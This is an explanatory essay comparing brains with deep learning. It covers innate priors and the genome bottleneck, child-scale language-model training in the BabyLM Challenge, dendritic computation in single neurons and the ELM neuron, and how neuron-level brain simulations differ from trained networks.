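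Much of this evidence concerns animals that mature quickly, and Zador calls humans an outlier because we spend so long learning. We can infer little about how a child learns algebra from a colt's first steps. His evidence about faces is more relevant. Human infants can tell faces apart soon after birth, and monkeys raised without seeing any faces prefer faces when they first see them. *Complex computation from developmental priors* adds that humans recognise face-like objects even in the womb.

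In these cases, evolution provides a basic structure and experience fills in the details. Place cells in the hippocampus are also partly innate and partly learned. Rat pups have a working map the first time they explore outside the nest, so the tendency to form place fields is innate, but the animal has to learn new fields in each new environment.

In *Building Machines That Learn and Think Like People* (2016), Brenden Lake and colleagues describe two kinds of "start-up software" that appear early in childhood. Intuitive physics lets infants track objects and rule out impossible movements, and intuitive psychology lets them treat other people as having goals and beliefs. A child who has both can learn a new task faster, because objects and people behave much as they did in earlier tasks.

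But early abilities aren't necessarily innate. A four-month-old awake ten hours a day has already had about 1,200 hours of experience. An infant could learn some of these abilities and then use them to learn everything else more quickly.

### What fits in a genome

The best-known argument for learning compares the size of the genome with the size of the brain. There are four possible letters at each position in DNA, so each base pair carries 2 bits. The rest of the calculation follows Zador's rounded figures for the brain:

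- Genome: 3.1 billion base pairs × 2 bits = 6.2 billion bits, or 775 megabytes
- Specifying which of 100 billion neurons a synapse connects to: log₂(10¹¹) ≈ 37 bits
- Specifying 100 trillion synapses: 10¹⁴ × 37 = 3.7 × 10¹⁵ bits
- Ratio: 3.7 × 10¹⁵ ÷ 6.2 × 10⁹ ≈ 600,000

The genome is therefore about 600,000 times too small to list the brain's connections. This estimate assumes that the whole genome is used to wire the brain, and it ignores the strength of each synapse. Correcting for either would make the gap larger. The genome of the worm *C. elegans* is large enough to list its connections, because its 302 neurons and roughly 7,000 synapses would take only about 7 kilobytes. The worm's wiring is also largely the same from one individual to the next.

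Learning doesn't necessarily have to supply the rest, because a short rule can specify a very large network. Zador's simplest example is a grid in which every neuron connects to its four nearest neighbours. In a convolutional network, one 3 by 3 filter applied at every position in an image of 1,000 by 1,000 pixels produces about 9 million connections from nine weights.

The calculation rules out a list of synapses in the genome, but it allows detailed wiring rules as well as general learning. Cannell and Zador both accept this. Cannell thinks the genome specifies the brain's modules and builds them by repeating simple patterns, so the 200 million neurons of the primary visual cortex may need no more instructions than a much smaller area. Zador thinks a compact set of rules can produce elaborate innate behaviour. *Encoding innate ability through a genomic bottleneck* (Shuvaev, Lachi and colleagues,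 2024) uses artificial networks to propose how a small genome could specify a complex circuit that works with minimal learning.

Zador adds that the limit may be useful. Rules that must fit into a small space are likely to be generic, and generic rules may work in situations that never arose during evolution. He thinks this could be why the visual and auditory cortex are wired so similarly, so he would also expect evolution to produce the uniformity that Cannell cites as evidence for learning. Zador points out that one lungfish has a genome more than 40 times the size of ours, so a larger human genome was possible. This is weak evidence because we can't tell from a genome's size how much of it affects the brain.

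### Learning and steering

Steve Byrnes, a physicist who became an AI safety researcher, has proposed a division of the brain that is compatible with both views. As Adam Marblestone describes it in the magazine Asterisk, the *learning subsystem* consists mainly of the neocortex, hippocampus, cerebellum and striatum. It does little useful at birth, but learns to model the world and make plans. The *steering subsystem*, mainly the hypothalamus and brainstem, is mostly hardwired. It controls innate reflexes and sends the signals that determine what the learning subsystem learns.

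The steering subsystem serves the same function as the loss or reward in AI. In 2016, Marblestone proposed that evolution had built many specific cost functions into the brain, which might train different parts of the cortex. The brain rewards things like food, warmth, play and exploration, because a reward for survival or reproduction alone would come too late to teach a young animal anything. In this account, humans learn social deception and squirrels learn to bury nuts because their steering subsystems reward different things, even though their learning subsystems have largely the same structure.

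A small innate signal can guide the learning of more complex concepts. In a 2012 model by Ullman, Harari and Dorfman, an infant begins with a simple detector for one object making another move. Whatever causes the movement is probably a hand, so the infant can use the detector to learn to recognise hands. People tend to look at their hands, so the infant can then use hands to learn to tell where someone is looking.

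It is harder to explain how innate signals could respond to learned ideas. A person may feel ashamed of a mistake made in front of an admired scientist, but the brainstem has no concept of a scientist. Byrnes proposes circuits called Thought Assessors, which learn to predict the steering subsystem's next response. For example, tickling combines mild signs of danger with overall safety, and the steering subsystem responds with laughter. An assessor receives signals from many neurons in the learning subsystem and keeps the connections that help it predict the laughter. As its predictions improve, more abstract mixtures of threat and safety, such as a joke, can set off the same response.

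Some evidence supports parts of this theory. A 2023 study found that a disproportionate share of the mouse brain's cell types are in the hypothalamus, midbrain and brainstem, as we'd expect if most of the brain's detailed evolved design were there. Young songbirds learn by comparing their own song with a memory of their tutor's, and their dopamine neurons respond when a note comes closer to the memory or moves further from it. The same circuits suppress these signals when the bird sings to a mate. Fruit flies have about 20 kinds of dopamine neuron, which send signals to different parts of a learning centre. These findings support the idea that brains use many specialised teaching signals, but Marblestone says the theory's details are far from validated.

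If the theory is right, most of the neocortex learns from scratch, which in Byrnes's sense means that it starts with little useful content and acquires it during life. The neocortex could do this without being a deep learning system. A program that starts with an empty memory and stores each event in it also learns from scratch, as does one that searches through possible models of the world for one that fits its input. Neither has to use many layers or follow a gradient. Byrnes doesn't expect today's language models to scale to general intelligence.

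### Words heard and words read

Children reach adult-like syntax by about age five, after hearing roughly 50 million words, according to Bazin, Barberousse and Yvon (2026) in *A retrospective analysis on the use of LLMs to study infant syntax learning*. They say current large language models typically train on trillions of words. One trillion is 20,000 times what the child has heard. Even GPT-2, from 2019, trained on 40 gigabytes of text. At six bytes per word, that is nearly 7 billion words, more than 100 times the child's total.

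This comparison somewhat overstates the difference, because models also use their training text to learn law, chemistry and programming, which no five-year-old knows. A more informative comparison is to train models on about as many words as a child hears and test them on what a child learns.

Researchers have done this since 2023 in the BabyLM Challenge, which limits training text to 10 million or 100 million words. Its main test of grammar, BLiMP, contains 67,000 pairs of sentences that differ in one grammatical detail, such as "The dogs near the house are asleep" and "The dogs near the house is asleep". A model gets a pair right if it gives the correct sentence a higher probability, so guessing would score 50%. Bazin and colleagues report that the best model scored 81% after training on 10 million words and 86% after 100 million. Individual people score about 90%, and a group's combined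 answers score 96%.

Models do much worse on the constructions that linguists use to argue for innate grammar. To turn "The boy who is laughing is happy" into a question, English speakers move the second "is", which belongs to the main clause, to the front. A learner following word order would move the first "is" and produce "Is the boy who laughing is happy?". Transformers trained on transcripts of conversations with children failed to follow the clause-based rule. On a newer test of such constructions, GPT-2 scored 65% after training on 10 million words. It barely beat chance at forming questions, and training on 50 million words did not help.

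*Findings of the Third BabyLM Challenge* (Charpentier, Choshen and colleagues, 2025) compares the new models from the 2025 round with baselines that include the previous year's winner. It gives separate scores for language tasks and for similarity to people, using measures such as how long readers spend on each word and how people inflect made-up words.

| Training text | Measure | Winning entry | Best baseline |
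|---|---|---|---|
| 10 million words | Language tasks | 58.3 | 57.3 |
| 10 million words | Similarity to people | 31.5 | 19.8 |
| 100 million words | Language tasks | 58.4 | 63.0 |
| 100 million words | Similarity to people | 20.4 | 26.5 |

The winners beat the baselines when trained on 10 million words but not on 100 million. On BLiMP, some models trained on 100 million words did about as well as a Llama model with 70 billion parameters, but they still fell well short of people on GLUE, a set of tests of language understanding. A child-sized amount of text therefore seems to be enough for a lot of basic grammar, but not for everything a child can do with language. *BabyLM Turns 4 and Goes Multilingual* (Choshen, Cotterell and colleagues, 2026) announces the fourth round, which adds Dutch and Chinese.

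BabyLM models also train on more text than the word limits suggest. The 2025 rules allowed ten passes through the text, so a model in the larger track could process a billion words. The organisers of an earlier round defended repetition by saying that people can keep learning from their memories. Bazin and colleagues object that the organisers did not justify this claim. The brain does replay past experience, but nobody has shown that a child replays every sentence ten times.

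These results don't establish the limit of what gradient descent can do with 100 million words. *Surprisal Theory is Tautological (without Rational Grounding)* (2026) points out that with so little data, a model's behaviour depends mainly on its inductive bias, including its architecture and starting weights. A failure may just mean that transformers have the wrong bias. Bazin and colleagues conclude that language models have not refuted the argument for innate grammar, and that the models' failures don't prove it either.

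Models and children may also use the same data differently. GPT-2 scored the same on BLiMP whether it was trained on 4.3 million words of conversations with children or on the same amount of Wikipedia text. Bazin and colleagues suggest that children may respond to something the models miss, such as whether the speaker is their caretaker.

### Evolution as pretraining

A common reply is that children only seem to learn from little data because evolution has already pretrained their brains. Zador describes two nested loops, in which evolution improves the genome over generations and learning improves the brain within a lifetime. Evolution drew on the experience of countless quadrillions of individuals. Training an artificial network from random weights has to replace both loops, so Zador suggests that "supervised evolution" would be as accurate a name for it as "supervised learning".

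Evolution probably explains part of the difference, but it can't have done the same job as pretraining. A pretrained model keeps all its weights when it starts on a new task. At two bytes each, GPT2-XL's 1.5 billion parameters take up about 3 gigabytes, four times the capacity of the human genome. Evolution also had no English text to learn from, and modern humans have existed for only a few hundred thousand years. Evolution could have given children a tendency to listen to speech, useful wiring, and perhaps a bias towards certain grammars, but not a vocabulary.

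In AI, the closer counterpart to evolution is the work of the engineers who choose the architecture, the loss and the learning rule. Like evolution, they try many designs and keep the ones that work. Convolutional networks, whose design was partly inspired by the visual cortex, are one result. A child's lifetime is therefore a reasonable match for a single training run, though both learners start with an already improved design. If evolution mainly contributed a better design, engineers might find an equally good one without repeating evolution's quadrillions of lives.

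### Input other than words

Another reply is that children learn from much more than words. They see the objects people talk about, handle them, and find out what happens when they drop them. Hasson and colleagues note that many of these activities also provide a clear error signal, because a child learning to walk or pick up food can tell whether each attempt worked.

In 2024, Wai Keen Vong and colleagues at New York University tested what a network could learn from a child's experience. They used 61 hours of video from a camera that one child wore on his head at intervals between the ages of 6 and 25 months. The network learned to match each frame with what people were saying at the time rather than with other utterances. It could then pick which of four pictures matched a word about 62% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing. A general learner can therefore pick up some word meanings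 from a small part of one child's life. But the test covered only words for visible things, and matching words to pictures requires much less knowledge of language than holding a conversation.

Adding pictures has not yet made BabyLM models better at language. The best model trained on both images and text scored 55.8 on the language tasks, compared with 63.0 for the best text-only model trained on the same number of words. Charpentier and colleagues think the image-and-text track's reliance on ready-made image features may partly explain this. Models that learned by interacting with a larger model also did worse than the best text-only models.

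Vision can't be the whole explanation, because children born blind also learn to talk. Interaction and touch may matter a lot, but current experiments don't show how many words they could replace. Children also take in information through their other senses, which makes a word count a poor measure of their total input. The figure of 20,000 therefore can't be used to measure how much more efficiently the brain learns overall.

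### Learning throughout life

People also keep learning without losing most of what they already know. Networks trained by gradient descent have trouble with this, and a network with two weights shows why. It multiplies each of its two inputs by a weight and adds the results. Both weights start at 0. The first task is to produce 1 when both inputs are 1, and gradient descent raises both weights equally, to 0.5. The second task is to produce 0 when the first input is 1 and the second is 0. Training on this task alone lowers the first weight to 0 and leaves the second at 0.5. The network now gets the second task right, but its output on the first has fallen from 1 to 0.5.

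The network has enough capacity for both tasks, since weights of 0 and 1 solve them exactly. Gradient descent finds these weights if training alternates between the tasks. It overwrote the first task because training on the second didn't measure whether the network could still do the first.

According to the theory of complementary learning systems, the brain avoids this because the hippocampus replays new events to the neocortex, mixed with older experience. Engineers have borrowed the idea, as in DeepMind's 2013 program for playing Atari games, which learned partly by replaying stored experiences. But replay requires storing old examples and spending extra time training on them, which becomes harder when a system has learned from trillions of words.

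Marblestone writes in Asterisk that no current AI is capable of fully continuous learning, because its store of knowledge is fixed once training ends. A language model can still use new information in its input, such as a few examples of a task. But its weights don't change, so it loses the information when the text is no longer in its input, unless something saves the text and supplies it again.

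Even this temporary kind of learning takes a lot of data to acquire. Charpentier and colleagues looked into testing BabyLM models with prompts that gave no examples, instead of training them further on each task, but concluded that the models had seen too little text to develop this kind of learning reliably. They cite earlier work in which the circuits behind it appeared only after 2.5 to 5 billion tokens (words or parts of words). That is at least 50 times the number of words heard by a five-year-old, who can already learn the rules of a new game from a short explanation.

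Marblestone says many AI researchers think continuous learning isn't necessary, because a large enough model might already know enough. That is more plausible for work that depends on published knowledge than for a job where a new employee spends months learning things nobody has written down.

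## How much computation a single neuron does

Comparisons between brains and artificial networks often treat one neuron as the counterpart of one unit. *The Giant Hippocampus* (2026) points out that artificial networks generally get their complexity from the connections between units, whereas a pyramidal neuron also has a lot of complexity inside the cell. If one neuron performs as much computation as many units, the brain is equivalent to a much larger artificial network than its neuron count suggests.

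### Nonlinear dendrites

A pyramidal neuron receives its input at thousands of synapses along its dendrites. Many of the excitatory synapses have NMDA receptors, which let through much more current if the voltage around them is already raised. A synapse therefore has a larger effect when its neighbours on the same branch are active too. The current lasts for tens of milliseconds, so inputs can reinforce each other without arriving at the same instant. With enough input, a branch can produce a local spike.

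This lets a neuron do things that a unit can't. Suppose inputs A and B arrive on one branch and C and D on another, and each branch sends a strong signal to the cell body only if both of its inputs are active. The neuron fires for A with B or C with D, but not for A with C or B with D. No unit with weights *a*, *b*, *c* and *d* and a threshold θ can do the same. To fire for the first two pairs, it would need *a* + *b* and *c* + *d* to each be more than θ, so the four weights would add up to more than 2θ. But it must not fire for the other two pairs, so *a* + *c* and *b* + *d* can each be at most θ, which limits the same total to 2θ.

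Some human neurons can compute something like exclusive-or within a dendrite. *Dendrites and Efficiency* describes dendritic calcium spikes that are largest when the input just reaches the threshold and smaller when the input is stronger. Either of two inputs can therefore trigger a spike on its own, but both together suppress it. *Biophysical and computational insights from modeling human cortical pyramidal neurons* reports simulations in which a human neuron could produce about 25 independent NMDA spikes at once, compared with 14 in a rat neuron.

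In 2003, Panayiota Poirazi and Bartlett Mel modelled a pyramidal neuron as a two-layer network, with the dendritic branches as hidden units and the cell body as the output. Early models of this kind predicted a neuron's average firing rate, which is easier than predicting the timing of each spike.

### A deep network trained to imitate a neuron

*Single Biological Neurons as Temporally Precise Spatio-Temporal Pattern Recognizers* (Beniaguev, 2023) includes the best-known attempt to measure how much computation a single neuron does, which Beniaguev published with Idan Segev and Michael London in 2021. They started with a detailed simulation that solves equations for the voltage and currents throughout the dendrites of a layer 5 pyramidal neuron from a rat's cortex. They fed it random input for more than 200 hours of simulated time and recorded its output. They then used backpropagation to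 train artificial networks to predict, for each millisecond, whether the simulated neuron would spike and what the voltage in its cell body would be.

They measured the accuracy of the spike predictions with the area under the curve (AUC), the probability that the network gives a higher score to a randomly chosen millisecond with a spike than to one without. Guessing scores 0.5 and perfect prediction scores 1. They counted any network that reached 0.991 as a good match. They also tried to imitate a version of the neuron without NMDA receptors and a much simpler "integrate-and-fire" neuron, which adds up its recent inputs and fires when the total reaches a threshold.

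| Simulated neuron | Network that matched it | Input history used | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Integrate-and-fire | One hidden unit | 80 ms | 0.9973 |
| Pyramidal, without NMDA receptors | One hidden layer of 128 units | 43 ms | 0.9913 |
| Pyramidal, with NMDA receptors | Seven layers of 128 channels | 153 ms | 0.9911 |

The other networks that matched the full neuron all had between five and eight layers. The seven-layer network also explained 94.6% of the variation in the neuron's voltage. It still worked on clustered and synchronised inputs unlike its training data, so it had not just memorised the neuron's responses to random input.

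The depth came from the combination of NMDA receptors and the shape of the dendrites. The neuron became easier to imitate when the researchers confined its synapses to a smaller part of the dendrites. A network with only one hidden layer of four units could imitate a single branch from a mouse neuron with nine synapses on the branch. One of these units responded most when the synapses became active in order from the tip of the branch towards the cell body, so the branch was sensitive to the order of its inputs as well as their number.

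A network with an AUC of 0.991 can still produce many false alarms, because spikes are rare. If a neuron fires once a second, a network that wrongly predicts a spike in 1% of the silent milliseconds produces about ten false alarms for every real spike. Using 0.991 as the cut-off also affects how many layers the network needs. *Parallel functional architectures within a single dendritic tree* notes that performance had almost levelled off by four layers, so a slightly lower cut-off would have required fewer layers. Beniaguev and his colleagues say that the exact network sizes depend on the cut-off but the large effect of NMDA receptors doesn't.

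The neuroscientist Grace Lindsay cautions in Quanta Magazine's *How Computationally Complex Is a Single Neuron?* that the study compares a model with a simulated neuron. Nobody can yet record all the inputs and outputs of a real neuron, which may be more complex than the simulation.

### Smaller models of the same neuron

Beniaguev describes the size of his network as an upper bound, because training might have failed to find a smaller one. He suspected that the bound was fairly tight, since the same method had found a very small network for the integrate-and-fire neuron, but the bound turned out to be very loose in terms of parameters.

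In *The Expressive Leaky Memory Neuron* (2023), Spieler, Rahaman and colleagues used the same data to train a model designed to work more like a neuron. This model, the ELM neuron, has memory units that each fade at their own rate. At every time step, a small network with one hidden layer uses the new input and the current memories to update the memories. A weighted sum of the memories then predicts the voltage and the chance of a spike.

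The ELM neuron reached the same standard with about 53,000 parameters, compared with 9.2 million for the seven-layer network. Spieler and colleagues then built a version that added up the inputs from neighbouring synapses before passing them to the hidden layer, as if each group were a dendritic branch. This version needed 8,104 parameters, and the smallest version that still worked had 5,329, about 1,700 times fewer than the seven-layer network.

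The simulated neuron has 1,278 inputs, so an ordinary artificial unit receiving them would have 1,278 weights and a constant. The original network had about 7,000 times as many parameters as that unit, while the smallest ELM neuron has only about four times as many. The number of parameters isn't the same as the amount of computation, but one neuron now appears far less complex than the original network suggested.

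The simulated neuron still does more than compute a weighted sum. Spieler and colleagues needed 10 to 20 memory units for accurate predictions, and performance fell considerably when they removed the hidden layer. Memories that faded over about 25 milliseconds were the most useful. The number of layers is also less informative here, because the ELM neuron applies its one hidden layer repeatedly to its own memories, which makes the calculation deep over time.

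### Whether each neuron is a deep network

Some people concluded from the 2021 study that the brain is far more powerful than you would expect from its neuron count. Nautilus' *Why AI Lags Behind the Human Brain in Computational Power* (2021) suggests thinking of many neurons as deep networks with five to eight layers each. According to Quanta Magazine, most of the successful networks had about 1,000 artificial neurons. Multiplying this by the brain's 86 billion neurons gives about 86 trillion units.

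This calculation isn't justified. London told Quanta Magazine that the relationship between a network's number of layers and its complexity isn't obvious, and according to the article, needing 1,000 artificial neurons doesn't make a biological neuron exactly 1,000 times as complex. The size of an imitation depends on both how complex the original is and how well the imitator suits the task. That's why the ELM neuron could be so much smaller while imitating the same cell. A fair comparison would also measure how many biological neurons it takes to reproduce an artificial network to the same precision. If that number were also large, each system would look far more complex than the other.

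Multiplying by 86 billion has two further problems. Many neurons are not large pyramidal cells with thousands of synapses, so one such cell can't stand for all of them. The ratio for one neuron also needn't hold for a network, because a model can perform the same task as a group of neurons without reproducing each neuron's spikes to the millisecond.

A weaker version of the conclusion is reasonable. A pyramidal neuron combines its inputs in ways that one unit can't, so counting it as one unit understates what it does. But many comparisons between brains and AI count synapses instead of neurons, which already gives a large neuron thousands of parameters. Judging by the smallest ELM neuron, such a count might be too low by a factor of about four for this cell, rather than 1,000.

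Segev wants AI researchers to replace each simple unit with a small deep network. Zador told Quanta Magazine that it is an open question whether this would give any computational advantage, since engineers can also add more simple units. Researchers have begun to study this trade-off by connecting ELM neurons into networks. *Scaling Laws and Tradeoffs in Recurrent Networks of Expressive Neurons* (2026) describes one such network, with a recurrent layer of around a thousand neurons. *The Computational Value of Sensory-Aligned Receptive Fields Depends on Neuronal Expressivity* (2026) varies the number of memory units in each neuron while keeping the number of neurons fixed, then varies the number of neurons while keeping the memory units in each fixed.

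Spieler and colleagues trained a single ELM neuron to read a 128-by-128-pixel image one pixel at a time and decide whether a path connected two dots. It was right 77% of the time, on a task that standard transformers failed to learn. But this neuron had 150 memory units and about 100,000 parameters, far more than an ELM neuron needed to imitate the pyramidal cell, so we can't conclude that a real neuron could do the same.

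### Behaviour and useful function

Steve Byrnes draws nearly the opposite conclusion from the complexity of neurons. In *Building brain-inspired AGI is infinitely easier than understanding the brain*, he argues that the brain may do useful things in ways nobody can understand, but that the useful things must be fairly simple. His example is a circuit of about 30 neurons that produces a rhythm in crustaceans. After decades of work, researchers still can't fully explain how the circuit functions, but a programmer can produce a rhythm with one line of code.

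In *Thoughts on hardware / compute requirements for AGI* (2023), Byrnes applies this to the amount of computation a task needs. A laptop can multiply two numbers directly, or it can simulate every transistor of a pocket calculator multiplying them, which takes vastly more computation. Imitating the Super Nintendo, a 1990 games console that generally ran at 3 megahertz, is a real example. In the 1990s, ordinary 25-megahertz computers could imitate it well enough to play its games, sometimes with patches for particular games. A programmer who later tried to reproduce its behaviour perfectly struggled to get the program to run at full speed on a 3-gigahertz machine, which had 1,000 times the console's clock speed.

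Byrnes thinks dendrites may mostly perform simple logic. The neuron with inputs A to D, for example, computes "A and B, or C and D". A program could do this in a few operations without calculating any voltages. He suggests dividing estimates of the computation needed by about 100, because running the neurons' algorithm directly takes less computation than simulating them, though he says he has not justified that number.

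The ELM neuron partly supports this argument. Spieler and colleagues could add up inputs along short stretches of dendrite without losing much accuracy, so much of the detail in the original equations had little effect on the output. Even Beniaguev's larger network ran about 2,000 times faster than those equations. *Quantum error correction and biological error correction* (2026) notes that researchers also get useful results from models of large neural populations that treat neurons as simple on-off variables.

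But we can tell which details of a calculator's circuits don't matter because we know what a calculator is for, whereas nobody has identified the useful function of a typical pyramidal neuron. Its sensitivity to the order of inputs, for example, could be an accident of its shape, or the brain could depend on it to recognise movement or speech. Evolution can put accidents to use, as Byrnes accepts. He cites a 1996 experiment in which an evolved circuit of 37 logic gates relied on physical quirks of its chip and behaved differently on supposedly identical chips.

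Byrnes's argument is therefore most convincing for someone who wants to build a system with the same abilities as a brain, and helps much less with copying a particular brain without knowing which details can be left out. He is most confident about the neocortex, where he thinks every useful operation must help with prediction or action in some understandable way. He is less confident about the brainstem and hypothalamus, and thinks a microscopic worm may be harder to understand fully than human intelligence, because evolution could have found a use for any quirk of its few neurons.

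### Dendrites and learning

A deep network that imitates a neuron shows that the neuron's behaviour is complex, but not that the neuron learns by deep learning. Backpropagation trained the network, while the neuron it imitated was a fixed set of equations. A deep network can also learn to imitate a weather simulation, but that doesn't mean the atmosphere uses backpropagation.

If we think of a neuron as a deep network, most of its layers probably can't change much through learning. Beniaguev expects learning to change mainly the first layer, which corresponds to the synapses. The later layers represent the cell's shape and electrical properties, and largely stay the same, although experiments have shown that the electrical properties of a whole branch can change with activity. A cortex made of such neurons would still differ from a standard deep network, in which training adjusts every layer.

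von Hünerbein, Benitez and colleagues (2026), in *Dendritic structure enables powerful plasticity*, think the main benefit of dendrites may be in learning. They point out that the equivalence between neurons and deep networks could even suggest that dendrites are unnecessary, because a network of simple units can do the same computation. What simple units lack is somewhere to keep a second signal, separate from their output, that their synapses can use to work out an error.

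In a model by Robert Urbanczik and Walter Senn, ordinary inputs reach the dendrite, while a teaching signal goes directly to the cell body. Each synapse on the dendrite changes in proportion to its input times the difference between the cell's actual firing rate and the rate the dendrite alone would produce. If the dendrite would produce 5 spikes per second and the teaching signal raises this to 8, each active synapse strengthens in proportion to its input times 3. Once the dendrite can produce 8 by itself, the difference is zero and the synapses stop changing, whereas Hebb's rule would keep strengthening them.

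Each synapse computes the error from the two signals, whereas in Sacramento's model part of the cell holds the error. Recordings from freely moving animals show that dendrites can spike several times more often than the cell body, so the two can carry different signals. But the rule doesn't explain where the teaching signal comes from. Getting that signal to a neuron deep in a network is the credit assignment problem again, and other models in the review add circuits to deliver the error.

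von Hünerbein and colleagues conclude that dendrites are necessary for powerful learning that uses only local signals and has no separate phases. This is a narrower claim than saying that all learning in the brain needs them, because theories such as O'Reilly's do use separate phases. If they are right, though, it complicates Byrnes's argument. A simplified neuron might reproduce what a trained brain computes, but lose the structure that let the brain learn it. An engineer could replace that structure with backpropagation, whereas a simulation meant to keep learning as the original brain did would need to preserve its effects.

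## How a neuron-level simulation differs from a trained network

In a neuron-level simulation, a programmer supplies equations for how each neuron's voltage changes and a list of which neurons connect to which, and the computer calculates what happens next. This process has little to do with training, even when it uses the simplest equations in common use.

### The integrate-and-fire neuron

The leaky integrate-and-fire model treats a neuron's membrane as a slightly leaky store of electric charge. Its equation is

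τ × d*u*/d*t* = −(*u* − *u*₀) + *RI*

Here *u* is the voltage across the membrane and *u*₀ is its resting value, where it settles without input. *I* is the current flowing into the neuron and *R* is the membrane's resistance. Their product, the drive, is how far a steady current would eventually raise the voltage. The time constant τ sets how quickly the voltage responds. When the voltage reaches a threshold, the program records a spike and resets the voltage. According to *Integrate-And-Fire Models*, a neuron's spikes all look much the same, so only their timing can carry information and the model can ignore their shape.

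Take a time constant of 20 milliseconds (ms), a resting voltage of −65 millivolts (mV), a threshold of −50 mV and a steady drive of 20 mV. If the program moves forward 1 ms at a time, each step changes the voltage by a twentieth of the right-hand side:

- After 1 ms: −65 + (0 + 20)/20 = −64 mV
- After 2 ms: −64 + (−1 + 20)/20 = −63.05 mV
- After 27 ms: just below −50 mV
- After 28 ms: about −49.8 mV, so the neuron fires and returns to −65 mV

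The exact solution is 20 × ln 4, or 27.7 ms, which gives about 36 spikes per second. The threshold is realistic, since Naud and Gerstner say neurons fire at around −55 to −50 mV. A typical time constant is nearer 10 ms, which would halve the time between spikes.

This calculation uses no loss or gradient. The neuron has no target, and the program predicts the neuron's behavior without optimizing it.

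The program connects neurons by changing the voltage of each receiving cell whenever a sending cell fires. If each incoming spike adds 1 mV, 15 simultaneous spikes will make a resting neuron fire. The same spikes spread out over time may not, because only 37% of each increase remains after 20 ms. Inhibitory synapses lower the voltage instead.

More detailed models follow the same plan. Hodgkin–Huxley equations track the opening and closing of ion channels, so they produce spikes without a separate threshold rule. Multi-compartment models, such as the one Beniaguev's networks imitated, also divide the dendrites into sections, each with its own voltage. *Nonlinear integrate-and-fire models* (Gerstner, Naud and Paninski, 2014) says that models with detailed ion channels can match recordings very accurately but are hard to analyse, which is why simpler ones remain popular.

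### Five differences from deep learning

| | Deep learning | Neuron-level simulation |
|---|---|---|
| Source of the parameters | Training, usually from random weights | Measurements of a nervous system, plus estimates where these are missing |
| What the program optimises | A loss | Nothing, unless researchers first fit the parameters |
| What learns | The weights, during training | Nothing, unless the equations include synaptic plasticity |
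| Test of success | Performance on new examples | A match with the original's activity and behaviour |
| Typical failure | A high loss, or poor results on new examples | Activity that differs from the original's, often for unknown reasons |

The measurements are usually incomplete. Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues (2025) explain in *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* that electron microscopes show which neurons connect but reveal little about the receptors and ion channels that determine how those neurons behave. If researchers have also recorded the animal's neural activity, they can tune the model to reproduce that activity. Otherwise they have to infer the missing values from the anatomy, which leaves many undetermined.

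Simulations and trained networks are also judged differently. A network trained to classify digits succeeds if it classifies them correctly, however it does so. A simulation of a person should reproduce that person's weaknesses, so if the person is bad at arithmetic, the simulation should be too. Zanichelli and colleagues suggest testing a simulation on neural activity that researchers didn't use to build it, on its behaviour in a simulated or robotic body, and on its response when someone switches particular neurons on or off.

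Failures are harder to diagnose in a simulation than in deep learning, where the gradient shows which way to change each weight during training. When a simulation doesn't match the animal, researchers have no such guide, and small errors can have large effects. If they underestimated the drive in the example by 30%, setting it to 14 mV, the voltage would level off at −51 mV and the neuron would never fire. Any neurons that depended on it might stop firing too.

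*Does davidad's uploading moonshot work?*, a 2023 discussion of a plan to copy human brains, describes the search for the cause. The fault could lie in the simulator, the brain scan, the biological recordings or something nobody thought to measure. Finding an unmeasured cause would take a deep understanding of the field. One participant worried that endlessly adjusting parameters could produce a very good fit that hides a bad model.

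### Fixed synapses, plasticity and fitted parameters

The simplest simulation keeps each synapse at the strength it had when researchers scanned the brain. It is like the trained digit network without the labels and backpropagation code. *A case that whole brain emulation research is net harmful* raises the possibility that a copy of the brain's electrical structure without learning would be fairly easy to make and already useful.

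Such a copy could hold information for a while in its ongoing activity, but it couldn't form lasting memories. *Does davidad’s uploading moonshot work?* compares the copy to the patient HM. HM would have been better off, because he could still learn slowly through repetition.

A simulation that continues to learn also needs an equation for how its synapses change, and that equation has to describe the brain's own learning rule, whatever that is. If researchers used backpropagation instead because it works well in artificial networks, the simulation could learn different things than the brain would from the same experiences.

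In the two-weight chain, the difference would appear after one learning step. Two identical copies, each with weights of 0.5 and 2, start with an output of 1. If the target is 0, one step of backpropagation lowers one copy's output to 0.59, while one step of Hebb's rule raises the other's to 1.13.

If the brain's learning rule approximates gradient descent, a faithful simulation that includes plasticity would also be doing deep learning in the *way of learning* sense, but only because it would reproduce the brain's rule.

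In other models, researchers use gradient descent to estimate the parameters they couldn't measure. Zanichelli and colleagues report that newer simulation software can calculate the gradients automatically. The result is usually a connectome-constrained network, whose wiring comes from a map of neural connections and whose unknown parameters come from training.

For example, suppose researchers have recorded a spike every 27.7 ms from the integrate-and-fire neuron but don't know the drive. They guess 30 mV, which would produce a spike every 13.9 ms. Let the loss be half the squared difference between the predicted and recorded intervals. With a step size of 0.1, gradient descent lowers the estimate to 29.1 mV after one step and 20.04 mV after 11, close to the true value of 20 mV.

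The researchers, not the neuron, perform this gradient descent. The loss measures how well the model matches a recording, not how well the animal performs a task. Using the same method to estimate a planet's mass would not show that the planet learns.

A model that fits the data well can also have the wrong parameters. If the time constant is unknown too, the fit could produce a neuron with a time constant of 40 ms and a drive of 30 mV, which fires every 27.7 ms, exactly like the original. But if the drive to each neuron is cut by 30%, the original stops firing while the other still fires about every 50 ms. More generally, Zanichelli and colleagues note that passive recordings often can't determine a model's parameters uniquely, so researchers need to disturb particular neurons and record what happens.

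A commenter on *8 examples informing my pessimism on uploading without reverse engineering* proposes surrounding a mouse with cameras and sensors, then training an artificial network to control a simulated mouse body the way the real mouse controls its own. This would be deep learning rather than a neuron-level simulation, because it would not model the mouse's individual neurons.

The network may copy only the behaviour it was trained on. Zanichelli and colleagues give the example of a language model trained on someone's diary. It might imitate the writer well, but if asked about a childhood memory that wasn't in the diary, it would probably make one up. A copy that reproduced the causes of the person's behaviour could retrieve the memory, or report that it had none.

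### Why a successful simulation wouldn't settle the question

Simulations and deep networks can run on the same chips and use much of the same arithmetic. A program simulating 1,000 neurons can store the synapse strengths in a 1,000 by 1,000 matrix and use a list of ones and zeros to mark which neurons have just fired. Multiplying the matrix by the list gives the input to every neuron. A layer of an artificial network computes its weighted sums in the same way. This shared arithmetic doesn't make a simulation a form of deep learning, since video games also use matrix multiplication to draw three-dimensional scenes.

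A successful simulation is also compatible with either view of the brain. Two animals could have the same wiring and neurons that obey the integrate-and-fire equation exactly, but synapses that follow a close approximation to the gradient in one animal and Hebb's rule in the other. Once researchers had measured both rules, they could simulate both animals with the same program, changing only the part that updates the synapses.

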